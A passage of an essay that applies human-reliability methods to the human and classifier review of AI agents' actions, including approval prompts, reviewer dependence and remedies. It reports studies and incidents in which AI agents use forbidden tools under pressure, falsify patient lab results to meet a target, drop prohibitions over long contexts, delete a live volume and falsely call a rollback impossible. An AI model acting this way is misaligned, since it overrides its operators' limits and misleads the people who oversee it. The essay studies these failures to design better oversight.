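In *Human Error Analysis in a Permit to Work System*, Jahangiri, Hoboubi and colleagues (2015) applied SPAR-H to the permit system at a chemical plant in Iran. They interviewed and observed the four people who ran the system, then rated the conditions for each step. The average error probability was 11.2%. The highest was 50.7%, for flammable-gas testing by a site worker with six months' experience.

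The estimate that this worker gets half the tests wrong was calculated rather than observed. Low experience and a poor procedure, the conditions in the example above, give an error probability of 1.5%. The rest comes from an adjustment for dependence, the assumption that one mistake makes the next more likely. The researchers classed the dependence between isolating the equipment and testing for gas as high because the same workers did both. The formula for high dependence is (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the error probability before the adjustment, so the result can never be below 50%, however skilled the worker is.

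A dependence formula estimates the chance of a second mistake only for cases where the first has happened. The study estimated a 5.6% chance, before any adjustment for dependence, that the worker would isolate the equipment wrongly. If the chance of a faulty gas test is 50.7% after that mistake and 1.5% otherwise, the overall chance of a faulty test is about 4%.

Jahangiri and colleagues calculate that a separate, qualified tester with a proper procedure would cut the 50.7% to 6.4%. Almost all of that reduction comes from moving the task from high to low dependence, for which the formula's minimum is 5%. Removing all dependence adjustments would lower the average for the whole permit system from 11.2% to about 1.6%.

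The figures are still useful for deciding which step to examine first. An earlier study, by some of the same researchers using a different method, also ranked flammable-gas testing as the most error-prone step. But its estimates ranged from 4.4% to 38.3%, which is a reason not to treat either study's figures as failure rates.

The lowest error estimates were 0.5% each, for signing the permit and for revalidating it after a shift handover. That may be a fair estimate for a supervisor who is trying to do the step properly, but on Piper Alpha the joint inspection at handover had lapsed altogether. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* uses SPAR-H estimates as the probability that people deviate from a rule, so its figures will be far too low wherever deviation has become normal.

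### Rare dangers, routine exceptions and watching

Suppose a developer gets 200 approval prompts a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. Reading them all would take more than an hour a day, and the developer would see one dangerous command every 50 working days on average, after about 56 hours of reading. Skimming is understandable, and almost every day it has no bad consequences.

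HEART's multiplier of 1.4 for boredom seems small beside this, but error-rate multipliers suit tasks that people normally get right. When Anthropic's testers went from blocking 17% of dangerous commands to blocking 5%, less than a third as many, their error rate rose only from 83% to 95%, a factor of about 1.15. Bell and Williams also say that researchers still lack good figures for tasks that mean little to the person doing them, and that technology is making such tasks more common.

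Even an attentive reviewer can make the wrong decision with poor information. The night shift on Piper Alpha could not have learned about the missing valve from the pump's permit, however carefully they read it. For approval prompts, the best evidence on the effect of information comes from a classifier rather than from people. When Yang and colleagues added the limits of the task to each request, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%. A person reviewing a command needs the same facts, such as which database it affects and whether a backup exists.

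Routine exceptions spread because they usually do no harm. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 2,000 uses, someone who takes it once on each of 250 working days has an 88% chance of avoiding an accident that year. More than half of the people who did this for five years would never have an accident, so the precaution would seem unnecessary to them. The South Korean study counted only two deliberate violations, but many of the accidents it attributed to lapses involved a skipped risk assessment or a permit that nobody issued. At some of those sites, the omission may have been routine.

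Monitoring is hard because the automation normally works. At Buncefield, the tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05, about two and a half hours before petrol spilled. A supervisor might have noticed that the level was not rising during a delivery, but alarms were supposed to make watching that closely unnecessary. The gauge also stuck close to the time when people are least reliable, according to Bell and Williams.

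A person who reviews an agent's action after a classifier has approved it may similarly assume that most of the checking is done. Anthropic tested its people and its classifier separately, so its results do not show how much a classifier's approval would influence a human reviewer.

### Do rules addressed to an agent weaken too?

Experiments have found that many agents break stated rules more often when a task becomes difficult or long, even though agents don't get tired. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated tasks with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could either break the rule or leave the task unfinished.

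The agents then received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. The six kinds of pressure included deadlines, financial losses and shortages of computing resources. On average, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool with no pressure | By the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
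| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |

The increase is about threefold for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21-fold for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so no single multiplier like HEART's would fit all agents. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the breaches, since in more than 99% of cases the models stated that the tool was not allowed. Giving the same forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average breach rate from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the warning still named the tool.

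The length of the test may explain some of the increase. An agent had up to 12 turns before the pressure began and up to 156 by the end, and a single use of the prohibited tool at any point counted as a breach. Longer runs therefore gave the agents more chances to break the rule and more experience of the safe tool failing. But in some models, more than 90% of the breaches came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages also had an effect. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

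*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a performance target in 40 scenarios where meeting it honestly was difficult or impossible. The results have since been updated with newer models, and violation rates still vary widely, from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify. Read-only access to the patient records would have prevented this whatever the agent decided.

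The benchmark has no version without a target, so it cannot show how many violations the pressure caused, but it does compare two levels of pressure. The average violation rate across the 12 models was about 29% when the instructions only described the target as desirable and about 33% when they said it had to be met. GPT-5.5 and two other models had slightly lower violation rates under the stricter wording.

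Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score is encouraging, but it covers only 80 runs, two for each scenario. Li and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate across scenarios of this kind could be as high as 8.8%. Good behavior under one kind of pressure also does not guarantee good behavior in other situations. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the same model kept attacking a real company in all four of its runs.

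#### Longer tasks

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a simulated software fault. Early in the task, each agent read a policy that listed three things to include in every response and five to avoid. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time.

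Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. Failures increased with the amount of text in the context, not with the number of turns. All eight rules concerned wording or format, so the figures do not measure how quickly an agent would start to ignore a ban on deleting data. But a supervisor who only checks that each response contains the required audit marker could wrongly conclude that the agent is following its policy after it has stopped obeying the prohibitions.

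Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested trip-planning agents. In some runs they extended tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in others they made the tools unreliable. Both changes lowered compliance, especially with explicit limits such as the budget. Jiang and Tang argue that agents under pressure knowingly break rules to finish the task. These early results fit that explanation, but an agent that loses track of a long plan will also exceed its budget.

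Long contexts do not always make agents more dangerous. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals of harmful requests shifted inconsistently as the context grew. At 100,000 tokens (usually words or parts of words), some models' performance fell by more than half on both harmless and harmful tasks.

### Speed and parallel agents

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In that time, a person would have had to notice the command, realise that the volume was live and find a way to stop the agent. Even then, stopping the agent might have been too late, because it needed only one request to delete the volume.

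An approval prompt avoids this problem because the agent waits for an answer, but the time pressure returns when one person supervises many agents. If ten agents each ask for approval every two minutes, the reviewer gets 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the reviewer can check only 120 an hour. The other 180 must wait or go through without a proper check. Under SPAR-H, this counts as inadequate time, which means failure is certain.

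More requests also create more opportunities for a mistake. A reviewer who wrongly approves 5% of dangerous requests has a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20, if the errors are independent. If the agent's credential doesn't permit the dangerous actions, all 20 requests fail, however quickly they arrive.

### Remedies for weak review

Reducing the number of prompts saves time, but it may not make people more careful with those that remain. It did not in Yan's short experiment, though a developer who gets two prompts a day instead of 200 might behave differently.

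Planted test cases at least let a company measure the problem. If 100 developers each get one harmless but obviously wrong command in a day and 14 of them stop it, the true share of such commands that developers stop is probably between about 8% and 22%. Planted commands also make suspicious requests more common, about one in 200 instead of one in 10,000 in the earlier example, which might keep people alert. Similarly, frequent overreach is one possible reason Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers.

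SPAR-H estimates a tenfold lower error rate when people have adequate time rather than barely enough, which supports forced delays if reviewers spend the extra time checking. A 30-second delay would take one minute a day if applied to two important prompts, but 100 minutes if applied to 200, which would give people a strong reason to switch the prompts off.

How much a second reviewer helps depends mainly on how independent they are of the first. SPAR-H's dependence formulas give a rough estimate of this effect. The table assumes that each reviewer alone would miss 10% of dangerous requests.

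| Dependence between the reviewers | Chance that the second also misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Under SPAR-H's rules, two checks by the same crew, in the same place and close together in time, are completely dependent, so a colleague at the next desk who glances at the same prompt would add nothing. Checks by different crews at different times have low dependence. These categories are expert judgements too, but they sensibly imply that the second reviewer should work separately, preferably with another source of information, such as the hosting company's own list of live databases. Bell and Williams even include a small penalty, a factor of 1.2, for each person beyond those a task needs, although the evidence is thin and includes a study of driving tests.

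Gamage found that repeating the rules to agents restored their compliance if it had not yet fallen too far. Repeating the rules takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is still a procedural control. Jiang and Tang propose keeping signals of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions. An operator could do something similar by not telling a reviewing model about the deadline. Taking away the forbidden tool is more reliable than either, because the agents in *PropensityBench* could break the rule only while they had that tool.

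### What procedures can do that interlocks cannot

Unlike an interlock, which can block only what its designer foresaw, a person can respond to something new. In Rae's view, the survivors of Piper Alpha lived because they abandoned the emergency plan. Lemkin recovered his data by trying a rollback that Replit's agent had called impossible. Both cases support leaving room for human judgement more than they support written procedures.

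People are also least reliable when a task is unfamiliar, the condition with the largest multiplier in the HEART table. If someone makes an error once in 1,000 attempts at a familiar task, unfamiliarity could raise the rate to 1.7%, and adding extreme time pressure could raise it to almost 19%. An operator who wants people to handle unforeseen problems therefore has to give them time to think, which often means an engineered control that stops the process, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions.

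Agents can adapt to new situations too, but this flexibility makes it harder to keep them to a rule. Jiang and Tang observe that an agent may treat breaking a rigid rule as sensible adaptation when the rule hinders timely action. Sometimes the agent will be right, so an operator can let it ask for an exception, as long as someone else grants it.

Procedures can work very well when breaches are easy to see and someone acts on them, as with the eye protection rule at the Norwegian metalworking site. A supervisor can see whether someone is wearing goggles, but not whether a developer has read a prompt. Review of an agent's work is most likely to succeed when it leaves evidence that is just as easy to see. For instance, before an agent replaces a live database, the software could require the reviewer to enter the database's name and the time of its last tested backup, and release the command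 only if both answers match the hosting company's records.
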